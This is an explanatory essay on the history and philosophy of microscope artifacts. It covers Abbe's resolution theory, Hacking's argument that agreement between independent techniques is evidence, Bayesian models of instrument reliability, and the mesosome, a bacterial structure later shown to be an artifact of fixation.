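Electron microscopes eventually showed that the marks on the Podura scale are tiny spines, according to *Scale of Podura*, a page on a collector's website. Seeing them as exclamation marks was therefore closer to the truth than seeing them as beads. The scale of the silverfish, *Lepisma*, which was already a test object in the 1830s, has real lines that even a weak objective shows. A better objective, with the light suitably narrowed, also reveals an intricate pattern of beads and cross-lines, but *Scale of Lepisma Saccharina*, from the same collector, reports that electron microscopy has shown these to be artifacts. They probably come from the way light bends and interferes in the scale.

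A false pattern can still be useful for comparing lenses. If the pattern appears only when a lens collects light over a wide enough angle, then a lens that shows it collects light over a wider angle than one that doesn't. A microscopist can therefore rank lenses without knowing what the scale looks like, but the ranking is not evidence that the beads are real.

Friedrich Nobert, a German instrument maker, avoided much of this difficulty by making the specimen himself. He attached a diamond point to a machine built for dividing circles and cut parallel lines into glass. His first test plate, in 1845, had ten bands of lines. *Friedrich Adolf Nobert (1806-1881)* gives their spacing in fractions of a Paris line, an old French unit. The spacing was a little over 2 µm in the coarsest band and a little over 0.5 µm in the finest. The finest spacing on his last plate was 0.11 µm. Because the machine's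 settings fixed the spacing, microscopists knew it in advance and could compare it with what the lens showed. They could also count the lines.

Nobert's plates only partly removed the circularity. He kept his ruling method secret, so others had to trust that his machine had ruled lines nobody had ever seen. The botanists Carl Nägeli and Simon Schwendener held that no machine could rule two identical bands, and Nobert conceded in an 1875 letter that the work was extremely difficult. But the anatomist Max Schultze found three of the plates unbelievably alike. *Test Objects* notes that the spacing of marks on natural specimens varies from one individual to another, so these were probably less consistent than the plates.

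Studying a kidney rarely requires separating fine parallel lines like those on the plates. The physiologist William Carpenter and a reviewer of his textbook warned that a maker who aimed only at separating such lines might sacrifice other qualities that a naturalist needs.

### Why fine lines disappear

In 1873 Ernst Abbe, a physicist who worked with the instrument maker Carl Zeiss in Jena, explained how a microscope forms an image of fine detail. He started with the simplest specimen, a grating, which is a plate with narrow, evenly spaced parallel slits.

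Light shines straight through the plate from behind, and each slit spreads it out in all directions. At an angle *θ* to the original beam, light from one slit travels farther than light from the next by *d* sin *θ*, where *d* is the distance between slits. If this extra distance is a whole number of wavelengths, the light from all the slits arrives in step and adds up. This happens when

*d* sin *θ* = *m*λ, with *m* = 0, 1, 2, 3 …

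In other directions the waves largely cancel, so the grating splits the light into separate beams. One goes straight on (*m* = 0), and on each side of it are a first-order beam (*m* = 1), a second-order beam (*m* = 2), and so on. Finer gratings send the side beams out at wider angles.

The objective focuses each beam that reaches it to its own point behind the lens. Beyond these points the beams spread out and overlap, and their waves reinforce and cancel one another to form the bright and dark stripes that make up the image of the grating. If the sines of two beams' angles differ by *s*, the beams produce stripes that correspond to lines λ/*s* apart on the specimen. For the direct beam and a first-order beam, *s* is λ/*d*, so the stripes correspond to lines *d* apart, which is the grating's true spacing.

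If the first-order beams miss the lens, the direct beam has nothing to interfere with. The observer sees an evenly bright field, and more magnification only enlarges it. A lens therefore has to collect at least one first-order beam as well as the direct light to show the detail.

How fine a grating can be before its lines vanish depends on the widest angle from which the lens accepts light. Abbe measured this with the *numerical aperture*, NA = *n* sin *α*, where *α* is that widest angle, measured from the axis of the lens, and *n* says how strongly the substance between specimen and lens bends light (1 for air, about 1.5 for oil). With light coming straight through the grating, the first-order beams enter the lens if λ/*d* is no more than NA. A microscopist can do better by tilting the light. The direct beam then just enters at one edge of the lens, and one first-order beam can enter at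 the opposite edge, so that the two differ by as much as 2 NA. The smallest distance between lines that the lens can show is therefore

*d* = λ / (2 NA)

In green light of 0.55 µm, a very good lens in air, with a numerical aperture of 0.95, can resolve details 0.29 µm apart, and a lens in oil with an aperture of 1.4 can resolve details about 0.20 µm apart. The surviving objective of Lister's microscope has an aperture of 0.16, which gives a limit of 1.7 µm. This is about half the width of Milne-Edwards's globules, so even this weak objective should have been able to show whether a muscle fibre was a string of them.

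### Lines that are not there

Abbe's theory also predicts how to make a microscope show a false structure. Suppose the lines of a grating are 2 µm apart and the light has a wavelength of 0.5 µm. The first-order beams leave at an angle whose sine is 0.5 ÷ 2 = 0.25, and the second-order beams at one whose sine is 0.5. A lens with a numerical aperture of 0.6 accepts all these beams, and the observer sees lines 2 µm apart.

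The experimenter now places a small mask behind the objective, where each beam comes to a separate point. The mask blocks the two first-order beams and lets through the direct beam and the two second-order beams. The sines of the angles of neighbouring beams now differ by 0.5, so the lines in the image are 0.5 µm ÷ 0.5 = 1 µm apart. The observer sees twice as many lines as the grating has. The image is in focus, and the false lines can be perfectly sharp.

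The same result follows from adding up the waves. If *A*₀ is the strength of the direct beam, *A*₂ that of each second-order beam and *x* the position across the grating, the brightness of the image is

*I*(*x*) = [*A*₀ + 2*A*₂ cos(4π*x*/*d*)]²

This pattern repeats every *d*/2, or 1 µm. The lines double only if the grating sends out second-order beams. If the slits are exactly as wide as the bars between them, *A*₂ is zero and the lines vanish.

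A real grating with lines 1 µm apart would send out its first-order beams at the same angle as the second-order beams of the 2 µm grating. Once the mask is in place, the light that reaches the eye could have come from either. A better eyepiece or sharper eyesight would not help, because the mask has blocked the beams that distinguish the two gratings. The experimenter can find out which grating it is by removing the mask, or by counting the lines if the grating's spacing is known.

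Microscopes lose some beams even without a mask, because beams diffracted at wide angles miss the lens. The observer sees the image of a specimen that would have sent out only the beams that entered the lens. This only slightly softens the edges of a coarse specimen, but it can greatly change how detail near the lens's resolution limit looks.

The theory also gave microscopists practical checks. *Abbe Test Plate Slides* describes a test plate Abbe designed, with silvered and ruled bars under six cover glasses of different thicknesses. The microscopist focused on the bars with a narrow beam along the axis and then moved the beam to the edge. If a lens has no spherical aberration, the bars stay sharp because rays through its edge and middle meet at the same place. Blurring therefore shows that the lens has spherical aberration.

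### Did users need the theory?

English and American microscopists resisted Abbe's account for years. Hacking traces this resistance through successive editions of *The Microscope*, a standard American textbook by Simon Gage. The book had long quoted a president of the Royal Microscopical Society who inferred from Abbe's work that seeing with a microscope could not be compared to ordinary seeing. The 1901 edition added that many people favoured the older view that the two are alike. By 1916 Gage allowed that "very striking experiments" supported Abbe, but objected that ordinary microscope use never involves the conditions of those experiments. The 1941 edition kept essentially the same passage.

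Hacking considers this a fine example of a research programme in decline, but Gage had a point. Second-order beams leave the grating at wider angles than first-order beams, so when light comes straight through the specimen, a round lens that admits the second order also admits the first. The doubled lines appear only if someone blocks the first-order beams with a mask. Most tissue also contains no regular grating, and a biologist who sees a cell nucleus at moderate magnification has little reason to suspect that it is an artifact of missing beams.

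"Never" is too strong, because microscopists sometimes block the direct beam on purpose to make a specimen shine against a dark background. If they do this with a stop behind the objective and send the light straight through, only the two first-order beams of the 2 µm grating remain. The sines of their angles differ by 0.5, so the image again shows twice as many lines as the grating has. People who tested lenses on diatoms also worked close to Abbe's conditions. They tilted the light as far as possible and looked for regular marks at the limit of what the lens could separate, where losing a single beam can change or remove the pattern. Gage's objection therefore applies much better to a biologist examining tissue than to someone deciding what a diatom looks like.

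Hacking argues on other grounds that Abbe's theory is no reason to doubt microscopes. In his view, people need theory to make a microscope but not to use one. Biologists learn to tell artifacts from structure by handling specimens, and hardly any of them know enough optics to satisfy a physicist. Someone who uses an interference microscope, which shows differences in how much parts of a specimen slow down light, soon learns to ignore the fringes it puts around objects, whether or not she can explain them.

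Hacking has some good historical evidence. Hodgkin and Lister corrected the mistake about globules 46 years before Abbe published his theory of the microscope, and people rightly believed much of what they saw through microscopes whose workings they misunderstood. As late as 1910, the best English instruments, which craftsmen had developed largely by trial and error, were at least as good as those from Zeiss. Hacking also describes a microscope that produced pictures of ring-shaped molecules. Physicists first thought the pictures were a kind of shadow and later attributed them to diffraction, but they went on trusting them.

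Lister's case supports Hacking less clearly than its date suggests. Lister didn't need a theory of diffraction, but to make an instrument worth practising with, he needed to know where a lens has the least spherical aberration. Practice alone didn't protect Milne-Edwards, who had also handled plenty of specimens. Practice teaches people to recognize an artifact when something corrects them, for instance when the fringe stays put while they move the cell, or when a needle passes through the place where the supposed object should be. Someone studying the finest marks on a silverfish scale gets no such correction. *Test Objects in Victorian Microscopy* relates that microscopists even trained beginners on test objects, and a beginner who worked hard on the silverfish would have become very good at bringing out cross-lines that the scale does not have.

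For most of what biologists looked at, then, Hacking is probably right that practice did more than theory to help them tell real structure from artifacts. Theory mattered most at the edge of what a lens could show, where microscopists could learn little from practice. The lines in the finest band of Nobert's last plate are 0.11 µm apart. Separating them in green light would take a numerical aperture of 2.5, well beyond what glass and oil allow. By Abbe's formula, even an experienced microscopist who sees separate lines in that band through an ordinary light microscope is looking at an artifact.

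## Why does agreement between independent techniques count as evidence?

A microscope with a certain mask behind its lens shows twice as many lines on a grating as are really there, and looking again through the same microscope won't correct the count. Drawing a very fine needle across the grating and recording the bumps would give the right number, because the needle doesn't rely on light. If the needle had also found the extra lines, there would be good reason to believe in them. Ian Hacking gave the best-known version of this kind of argument, using an example from his first experience in a laboratory.

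### Dots in blood platelets

Blood platelets are tiny cell fragments that help blood clot. An electron microscope, which forms an image with electrons instead of light, shows small dots in them even at low power. Biologists called the dots "dense bodies", meaning only that they are dense to electrons and show up without any stain. The dots moved and changed as cells developed or became diseased, so biologists guessed that they might do something important in the blood. But the microscope could have been producing the dots, and Hacking's mentor, Richard Skaer, expected to prove that it was.

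In the test that *Microscopes* describes, experimenters fixed slices of platelets to a metal grid with a capital letter in each square and photographed them with an electron microscope. They chose slices in which the dots formed a striking arrangement and prepared them for a fluorescence microscope, in which stained parts of a specimen absorb light of one colour and give off light of another. They used the letters to find the same slices again. They could compare the two sets of pictures because a good light microscope shows about as much detail as an electron microscope at low power. The dots were in the same places in both, relative to the grid and to the rest of the cell. After five minutes with the finished pictures, Skaer saw that he had been wrong.

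Electrons passing through a slice and a dye giving off light have almost nothing in common physically. Hacking argues that it would be "a preposterous coincidence" if both processes repeatedly produced the same arrangement of false dots. The case is also a little stronger because Skaer was hoping for a mismatch, unlike Lowell, who was hoping for canals when he looked at Mars.

Despite the argument's fame, Hacking considers agreement an excellent but not conclusive reason to call something real. He compares it to seeing dark patches in the same spot on a hot road from several angles and concluding that they are puddles and not a mirage. That conclusion could still be wrong. Agreement is also not the only ground for belief, since biologists can inject fluid into part of a cell and watch what happens, or analyse its chemistry. And we can't tell from two matching pictures what the dots are. In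 1947 *Life* magazine put an electron micrograph on its cover as the first photograph of the gene. The molecular biologist Gunther Stent later remarked that the title made no sense, given how little anyone then understood about genes.

Nederbragt (2003), in *Strategies to improve the reliability of a theory*, also points out that both microscopes imaged the same slices, so any dots that formed when the blood was collected, stored or prepared would have appeared in both pictures, in the same squares. Skaer's test ruled out the electron microscope as the source of the dots, but not the preparation.

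### The odds against a coincidence

Hacking puts no number on the coincidence, but a simple model shows what the argument depends on. Suppose that a slice has 100 places where a dot could appear, and that each picture shows five dots. The number of possible arrangements is

(100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ÷ (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 75,287,520

If each technique scattered five false dots at random, the two pictures would have a 1 in 75,287,520 chance of matching exactly. If the dots are real and both techniques work, the pictures should match nearly every time. A match is about 75 million times more likely if the dots are real than if they are random artifacts.

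That figure is far too generous, because it assumes that the two techniques have no way of going wrong together. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that they share an error, such as clumps from the preparation, that puts the same false dots in both pictures. The chance of a match between artifacts becomes

0.01 + 0.99 × (1 ÷ 75,287,520) ≈ 0.01

and agreement favours real dots by only about 100 to 1. The accidental matches have become too rare to affect the result. With ten dots in place of five, there would be about 17 trillion possible arrangements, but the ratio would still be 100 to 1. To do better, the experimenters would have to make a shared error less likely, perhaps by preparing fresh blood in a different way.

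A ratio of 100 to 1 is still enough to change most people's minds. Someone who initially thought the dots were nine times as likely to be artifacts as to be real would end up about 92 per cent sure that they were real.

Most of the evidence here comes from the match in position. Suppose the two microscopists had reported only that they saw dots in platelets, and that each technique independently produces false dots in half of all specimens. They would both see dots in a quarter of specimens even if none were real, so their agreement would favour real dots by at most 4 to 1. They might not even have seen the same dots, since the electrons could pick out grains of one substance while the dye marked grains of another. The lettered grid let the experimenters check that both pictures showed dots in the same places on the same slice.

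A match is weaker evidence if only a few arrangements are possible. If false dots of both kinds tend to collect in the same ten places, perhaps along a membrane, the number of arrangements falls to 252. An experimenter therefore needs to know where artifacts usually appear to judge how surprising a match is.

### Thirteen routes to one number

The French physicist Jean Perrin used the same kind of reasoning to argue that molecules exist, which some eminent scientists had doubted not long before. In *Les Atomes* (1913) he listed thirteen ways to estimate Avogadro's number, roughly the number of molecules in 2 grams of hydrogen. The methods drew on phenomena as different as the flow of gases, the jittering of tiny grains in water (Brownian motion), the blue of the sky and the decay of radium. The results ranged from about 6.0 × 10²³ to 7.5 × 10²³, and the modern value is 6.02 × 10²³.

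These measurements were fairly rough. But if there were no molecules to count, there would be no reason to expect the routes to agree even on the number of zeros. If each route could have given any of ten powers of ten, the chance of thirteen unrelated errors all giving the same one would be one in a trillion. Some of the routes were related, however. Four used Brownian motion, four used radioactivity, and two used the way that uneven density in a gas or liquid scatters light. If each family counts only once, six routes remain, and the chance of an accidental agreement rises to one in 100,000. That is still strong evidence for Perrin's case, though much weaker than thirteen unrelated routes would provide.

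Philosophers often call a result like Perrin's *robust*. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, uses the word for anything that stays the same across several independent ways of detecting, measuring or deriving it. In the four steps he describes, a researcher collects a variety of independent methods, looks for what their results have in common, works out the conditions under which the agreement holds, and explains any cases where it fails.

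Wimsatt also compares a single long argument with several short ones. If an argument has ten steps, each with a 1 per cent chance of error, it contains at least one error about 9.6 per cent of the time. Two such arguments with no steps in common both go wrong only about 0.9 per cent of the time. In general, if each of *m* independent routes has a chance *p* of failing, the chance that they all fail is

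*p* × *p* × … × *p* = *p*ᵐ

False agreement should be rarer still, because the routes also have to fail in the same way. But if all the routes share one step that fails 1 per cent of the time, the chance that they all fail can't drop below 1 per cent, however many routes the researcher adds. Wimsatt uses the term "illusory robustness" for agreement between routes wrongly presumed to be independent. One of his examples is a pair of psychological tests whose scores agree because both use the same method.

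Agreement also isn't evidence if the instruments would have given the same results whatever they were pointed at, like two stopped clocks that show the same time. This was fairly unlikely in Skaer's experiment, because the arrangement of dots differed from one specimen to another.

Wimsatt's fourth step is easy to neglect, but one of his examples shows why it is needed. Scientists combined many spacecraft pictures of Mars to average out random noise and make the planet's fixed features clearer. The procedure also removed Deimos, one of the two moons of Mars, because it was never in the same place twice. The scientists knew that Deimos was there and adjusted the program to bring it back, but an unknown moon might have been removed without anyone noticing. Disagreement between techniques therefore doesn't prove that something is an artifact. Hacking mentions that some techniques don't show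 dense bodies either, and this may be because they don't respond to whatever the bodies are made of.

### Independent in what respect?

According to Nederbragt, two methods can be independent because they use different physical processes or because their interpretation rests on different theoretical assumptions. He illustrates this with a study of infected cow udders that he had advised on. The researchers wanted to know whether the bacterium *E. coli* gets inside udder cells. They put bacteria on a layer of cultured cells, added an antibiotic to kill the ones outside, then broke the cells open and counted the survivors, which should all have been inside. But the cells might have made an enzyme that broke down the antibiotic close to their surface, protecting bacteria that were stuck to the outside.

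Trying a second antibiotic would not help much, because it would rely on the same assumption that antibiotics reach every bacterium outside a cell. An electron microscope picture of a bacterium inside a cell doesn't depend on that assumption and is made by a different physical process. The researchers published their counts without such a picture, relying on earlier papers that had justified the method. When Nederbragt looked up older papers on invading bacteria, he found that many experimenters had used two or more independent methods.

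Methods can measure different things and still rely on the same assumption. Perrin's methods based on Brownian motion measured different things, such as how far grains wandered and how they thinned out with height. But to calculate Avogadro's number from these measurements, he had to assume that a grain in water has the same average energy of motion as a molecule of gas. If that had been false, these methods could all have been wrong for the same reason.

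Hacking counts several kinds of light microscope as physically unrelated because they use different properties of light. For many purposes they are, but two light microscopes whose lenses miss the same diffracted beams may both show the same false lines. Calling two techniques "independent" is therefore uninformative unless we specify which error they are supposed not to share. Skaer's techniques were independent with respect to damage or distortion by the electron beam, but they could share errors caused by how the blood was stored.

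### When one instrument beats two

Varied evidence generally seems better than more of the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this among the principles that can be proved with Bayesian methods, which use probability to describe how evidence should change belief. Bovens and Hartmann (2002) use the same methods in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* to show that the principle has exceptions.

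In their model an instrument is either perfectly reliable or useless, and nobody knows which. The chance that it is reliable is *r*. A useless instrument gives a positive report at random, with probability *a*, whether or not the thing it is supposed to detect is there. An experimenter can use one instrument twice or two instruments once each, and gets two positive reports either way. These reports are more likely if the thing is real than if it isn't, by a factor of

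- 1 + *r* ÷ [(1 − *r*)*a*²] for one instrument used twice
- (1 + *r* ÷ [(1 − *r*)*a*])² for two instruments used once each

| Chance that an instrument is reliable (*r*) | Chance that a useless one reports a positive (*a*) | One instrument, twice | Two instruments, once each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 26 | 12.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 234 | 592 |

In the first row, two positive reports from one instrument give more than twice as much support as one report from each of two instruments. A useless instrument of this kind rarely gives a positive report, so two from the same instrument are good evidence that it works. With two instruments, each has only one report in its favour. Two instruments are better when (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*) is less than one half, which happens when the experimenter has reasonable trust in both or knows that useless ones often give positive reports.

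Bovens and Hartmann also find cases where a second positive report lowers confidence in a hypothesis. This can happen when an experimenter uses one doubtful instrument to check several predictions, each fairly unlikely even if the hypothesis is true. If every result is positive, she may reasonably suspect the instrument. Milne-Edwards might have similarly suspected his lens when it showed globules in every tissue, although his theory predicted them all.

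How much this result weakens Skaer's reasoning depends on how instruments usually fail. In the model, a useless instrument makes a fresh random guess each time, but a hair in an eyepiece appears every time. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, shows that the advantage of varied evidence returns if unreliable sources have a systematic bias instead. If a useless instrument always repeats its first answer, a second report from it adds nothing, so in the first row of the table the figure for one instrument falls from 26 to 3.5, while two instruments still give 12.25. Claveau adds that sources can also be partly independent, and then more independence doesn't always mean more support.

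Both models treat a bad instrument's report as completely irrelevant to the truth. Yet Divini's telescope showed that there was something on each side of Saturn, even though it gave the wrong shape for the ring. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) tries to remove this limitation.

Since instrument artifacts usually recur, Claveau's version seems closer to microscopy, and Skaer was probably right to use a second kind of microscope. Bovens and Hartmann's result is still a reason to be careful with a new technique that nobody understands well. Sometimes an experimenter will learn more by testing the instrument she already has than by adding another.

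### The manufactured grid

Hacking's second argument starts from how the lettered grid is made. Someone draws a large grid in ink, with a letter in each square, and shrinks it photographically. A manufacturer then deposits metal along the lines to make a tiny disc. Under almost any kind of microscope, the disc shows the same letters as the original drawing. Hacking says he knows the image is accurate because people made the grid to be that way. To deny it, one would have to suppose that the shrinking process had produced something else, and that a dozen unrelated kinds of microscope all happened to show it as a lettered grid.

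His target was Bas van Fraassen, a philosopher who holds that accepting a scientific theory requires believing only its claims about things people can observe with their unaided senses. Jupiter's moons count as observable, since someone could travel there and look, but cells do not. Toon (2014) explains in *Empiricism for cyborgs* that van Fraassen compares the image in a microscope to a rainbow, which everyone present can see and photograph even though there is no coloured arch in the sky. Van Fraassen suggests treating microscopes as machines that make new things to look at, without taking a view on whether the images show real objects.

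Van Fraassen replied to Hacking in 1985 that two microscopes may agree because people have adjusted them until they do, perhaps by using one as the standard for the other. Even without such adjustment, two similar mechanisms could produce similar images of the same specimen without either image being faithful. He also found the grid argument circular. Hacking trusts the microscopes because they show the grid the manufacturer made, but he relies partly on microscopes to know that the manufacturer succeeded.

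The charge of circularity has some force, as it did with Nobert's ruled plates, but there are ways to weaken it. The manufacturer can shrink the drawing in stages and check the early ones by eye. The manufacturer can also check the spacing of the final grid without forming an image of it. If the bars are a tenth of a millimetre apart, a beam of green light sent through the grid makes a row of spots about 11 millimetres apart on a wall two metres away. This confirms the spacing but not the letters, and a determined sceptic can still object that it relies on a theory of light.

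Hacking had already written in 1983 that people design each kind of microscope on its own principles and spend years removing its faults before anyone uses it to study a particular structure. This partly answers the objection about adjustment, but Skaer's case has a simpler answer. Adjusting two microscopes on old specimens might make their images of those specimens match, but it couldn't put five false dots in matching places on a slice nobody had looked at before.

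Adjustment can do more harm after the first picture exists. Suppose the fluorescence picture is noisy and has faint specks in 50 of the 100 places. An observer who already knows where the five dots should be will look there first. If all five places contain specks, she can dismiss the other 45 as noise. With randomly placed specks, this raises the chance of a match from one in 75 million to about one in 36. Auzout described a similar effect of expectation when he found that knowing about Saturn's ring made him see a line between two points.

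Van Fraassen's wider doubt about unobservable things matters much less for identifying artifacts. If the same slice explains why the two pictures agree, the arrangement of dots came from the slice and not from the electron microscope, which is what Skaer wanted to know. Someone who speaks only of regularities among images can draw nearly the same distinction, because the dots in the electron micrograph predict where dots will appear in the fluorescence picture, while a mark that the electron beam made on the film does not. Deborah Mayo's "arguments from error", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes them, don't require settling whether realism is true either. On her account, experimenters learn that an error is absent when a procedure that would very probably have detected it does not find it.

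Toon separates whether people should believe in unobservable things from whether using an instrument counts as observing. He imagines a Martian with a microscope built into its head, and argues that if we would say the Martian sees cells, we should say the same of a scientist at a microscope. Even if he is right, the Martian could still mistake an artifact, such as a hair in the eyepiece, for part of the specimen. Van Fraassen's line between the observable and the unobservable doesn't separate objects from artifacts either. The surface of Mars is observable by his standard, since someone could go and look, but astronomers still drew canals on it that don't exist.

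Van Fraassen's point about adjustment is therefore the part of the dispute that experimenters can use. They can fix the microscope settings and the rule for what counts as a dot before comparing any pictures, and have two people mark the dots, each seeing only one picture.

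## How could microscopists accept a cell structure that was not there and doubt one that was?

Skaer compared two pictures of the same slices of platelets, so he could not have noticed damage done before he cut them. Bacteriologists had this problem with the mesosome, a bag of folded membrane that they first saw in bacteria in 1953 and came to regard as an organelle, a working part of the cell. They saw it in several species and with more than one technique. Most biologists now think that living bacteria don't contain mesosomes, and that the chemicals used to prepare the cells produced them. Two leading cell biologists made the reverse mistake in 1949, when they argued that the Golgi apparatus, which nearly all animal and plant cells contain, was an artifact.

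### From "peripheral bodies" to an organelle

Many bacteria are only about a micrometre wide, so a light microscope shows very little inside them. An electron microscope shows much finer detail, but it works in a vacuum, where a wet cell would dry out and collapse. Microscopists therefore *fixed* the cells first, killing and hardening them with a chemical, usually osmium tetroxide. This chemical also darkens membranes in the picture because osmium is a heavy metal. They then replaced the water with resin and cut the hard block into extremely thin sections.

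In 1953 George Chapman and James Hillier saw "peripheral bodies" in sections of *Bacillus cereus*, close to where a new wall was growing across the dividing cell. In 1960, after methods for fixing and embedding specimens had improved, Philip Fitz-James described a body made of membrane in another species and named it the mesosome. Woutera van Iterson, who headed the electron microscopy laboratory at the University of Amsterdam, supposed these bodies were the bacterial version of mitochondria, which supply energy in larger cells.

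Other proposals followed. Ellar, Lundgren and Slepecky (1967), in *Fine Structure of Bacillus megaterium During Synchronous Growth*, studied cells that all divided at the same time and reported that division began when a mesosome folded inwards at the site of the new wall. Pontefract, Bergeron and Thatcher (1969), in *Mesosomes in Escherichia coli*, found mesosomes that linked the membrane to the cell's DNA and proposed that a pair of mesosomes divided the DNA. By 1974 the list of possible functions also included secretion, photosynthesis and making spores. Biologists had proposed most of these functions based on where mesosomes appeared and how many there were.

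A respected theory supported the idea about DNA. In 1963 François Jacob and colleagues suggested that a bacterium's two copies of DNA are attached to its membrane, which pulls them apart as it grows. Nanninga (2023), in *Molecular Cytology of 'Little Animals'*, recalls that electron micrographs had helped inspire this model. Van Iterson thought the contacts between mesosomes and DNA confirmed it, according to *The Bacterial Nucleoid*, a memoir by one of her former students. The theory therefore made the pictures more credible, even though similar pictures had helped inspire it.

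Some researchers also believed that they had isolated mesosomes. *Electron Microscopy During Release and Purification of Mesosomal Vesicles and Protoplast Membranes* (Popkin, Theodore and Cole, 1971) describes how *Staphylococcus* cells squeezed out small bubbles of membrane, 35 to 50 nanometres wide, when their walls were dissolved. The bubbles inside mesosomes in fixed sections were the same size, which seemed to be good evidence. But nobody had found an enzyme or other chemical that occurred only in mesosomes, so it was hard to show that the bubbles had belonged to a separate organelle. The 59-page review *Mesosomes* (Greenawalt and Whiteside, 1975), published in December of that year, still called them "membranous bacterial organelles" in its subtitle.

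### Fixed cells and frozen cells

A newer technique, freeze-fracture, let microscopists leave out the fixative. The microscopist freezes the cells, cracks them open in a vacuum, and deposits platinum on the broken surface at an angle. The electron microscope then shows the metal copy of the surface. Yeast cells frozen for this purpose could grow again after thawing, a good sign that freezing had not badly disturbed them.

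Nanne Nanninga, who worked in van Iterson's laboratory, began using freeze-fracture on *Bacillus subtilis* around 1967. At first the technique seemed to confirm that mesosomes were real, and in 1968 he and Charles Remsen each published a description of them in frozen cells. But Nanninga later found that young, unfixed cells had very few, while cells he had treated with osmium tetroxide before freezing had many. He reported this in *The Mesosome of Bacillus subtilis as Affected by Chemical and Physical Fixation* (1971). When he presented his results at conferences, he met disbelief and sometimes open hostility. Nanninga admits that he softened his opinion in the paper's last sentence, where he wrote only that "some care is needed" in drawing conclusions from fixed cells.

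In *Factors Influencing the Frequency of Mesosomes Observed in Fixed and Unfixed Cells*, Higgins and Daneo-Moore (1974) compared counts of mesosomes in fixed and unfixed cells. They grew *Streptococcus faecalis* under steady conditions, treated samples in different ways before freezing them, and looked for cells that had cracked lengthwise through the middle. For most treatments they examined at least 50 such cells, usually from two experiments.

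| Treatment before freezing | Cells with visible mesosomes |
|---|---|
| None, frozen directly | 2% |
| Spun down at 37 °C | 2% |
| Spun down at 37 °C, then glycerol | 27% |
| Chilled on ice and spun down | 6% |
| Chilled on ice and spun down, then glycerol | 50% |
| Glutaraldehyde (a fixative) for 60 minutes | 72% |
| Glutaraldehyde, then glycerol | 63% |
| Osmium tetroxide for 30 minutes | 65% |

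Mesosomes were about 92 per cent rarer in the unfixed samples without glycerol than in fixed cells. Glycerol is an antifreeze that microscopists often added to prevent ice damage. In ordinary thin sections, Higgins and Daneo-Moore found mesosomes in 78 per cent of cells fixed first with glutaraldehyde and 68 per cent of those fixed with osmium alone. These figures are close to those for frozen cells with the same fixative. Both techniques showed most mesosomes next to the growing cross-wall.

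Thin sections and freeze-fracture both showed bags of folded membrane in fixed cells, and the bags were really there. Microscopists mistakenly assumed that the bags had existed before the cells were fixed. Comparing pictures of fixed cells could not test that assumption, however closely the pictures agreed.

Higgins and Daneo-Moore nevertheless concluded that mesosomes were real. Nanninga had suggested that cells might keep making membrane while the fixative was killing them. Higgins and Daneo-Moore tested this by measuring how much radioactive material the cells built into DNA, RNA, protein and fats, and found that both fixatives quickly stopped all four processes. The cells had therefore not grown mesosomes during fixation. But the experiment did not rule out the simpler possibility that the fixative damaged or rearranged existing membrane.

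Some microscopists argued that unfixed cells had mesosomes that freeze-fracture did not show. A crack that follows the surface of a membrane exposes a broad, recognizable patch, but one that cuts straight across it leaves only a thin edge that is easy to miss. They proposed that mesosomes in unfixed cells usually broke straight across, and that fixatives and glycerol made the crack follow the surface instead. But when they checked the cell's outer membrane, neither glycerol nor the fixative glutaraldehyde had changed how often the crack followed the surface, so they had to suppose that mesosome membranes behaved differently.

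Microscopists had another reason to believe in mesosomes. When they stopped cells from making protein but let them keep copying DNA, the average area of mesosome in a section almost doubled. Mesosomes thus passed a version of the intervention check, since changing the living cell changed the image. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the fixative could have made mesosomes out of the cell's own membrane. A drug that changed the membrane could then have changed the size of the artifact.

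The same laboratory soon found a clearer link with fixation. Higgins, Tsien and Daneo-Moore (1976), in *Organization of mesosomes in fixed and unfixed cells*, added glutaraldehyde to cells and froze samples over time. Mesosomes became more common at about the same rate as the chemical linked the cells' amino acids together. This happened both at 37 °C and at 3 °C, where cells grow very little, if at all. The first mesosomes appeared near the edge of the cell, and their bodies then moved while their points of attachment stayed in place. The fixative could still have been making existing mesosomes easier to see. But if it also moved them, their final position was a poor guide to their function in a living cell, since most of the proposed functions depended on position.

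By the late 1970s many researchers regarded mesosomes as products of fixation. Jacques Dubochet and colleagues supported this conclusion in *Electron microscopy of frozen-hydrated bacteria* (1983), using a method that did not involve cracking the cells. They froze bacteria without letting the water form crystals, cut them into sections, and viewed the sections still frozen, without fixative or stain. They had to add glucose to prevent freezing damage. The knife also damaged the sections severely, but always in line with the cut, so they could recognize its marks. They could make out details of about 3 nanometres in the cell's outer layers, including a membrane 5.5 nanometres thick. They concluded that mesosomes were artifacts that appeared in large numbers during osmium fixation. Higgins and Daneo-Moore's explanation for missing mesosomes could not apply, because a section doesn't depend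 on which way a crack runs. If the cells had contained bags of similar membrane, some should have been visible.

### Trusting the technique because of the result

In 1974 a microscopist could have interpreted the glycerol figures in two ways. If mesosomes were real, freeze-fracture missed nearly all of them without glycerol, so adding it improved the technique. If they were artifacts, freeze-fracture was accurate without glycerol, and adding it made the technique less reliable. To decide which version of the technique to trust, the microscopist would already have needed to know whether mesosomes existed.

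The sociologist Harry Collins called this the *experimenters' regress* in his book *Changing Order* (1985). His main example was the search for gravitational waves. Around 1970 the American physicist Joseph Weber reported that heavy aluminium bars in his laboratory were detecting far more of these waves than anyone expected. Other physicists built similar detectors and found nothing. A good detector finds waves if they are there, so physicists could not tell which detectors were good until they knew whether there were waves to find.

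Sylvia Culp, a philosopher of science, called the same problem in laboratory work the *data-technique circle*. Scientists believe the data because a reliable technique produced them, and they call the technique reliable because it produces the right data. The way Higgins and Daneo-Moore chose which cells to count is a small example. They left out fractures that looked smeared or streaked, partly because these rarely showed mesosomes, so the result had become part of the standard for a good specimen. Bacteria fixed with osmium usually fractured badly, and in most experiments only 8 to 14 per cent of them showed mesosomes. The 65 per cent in the table comes from the best fractures. There were also good reasons to ignore smeared pictures, and the thin sections supported the higher figure.

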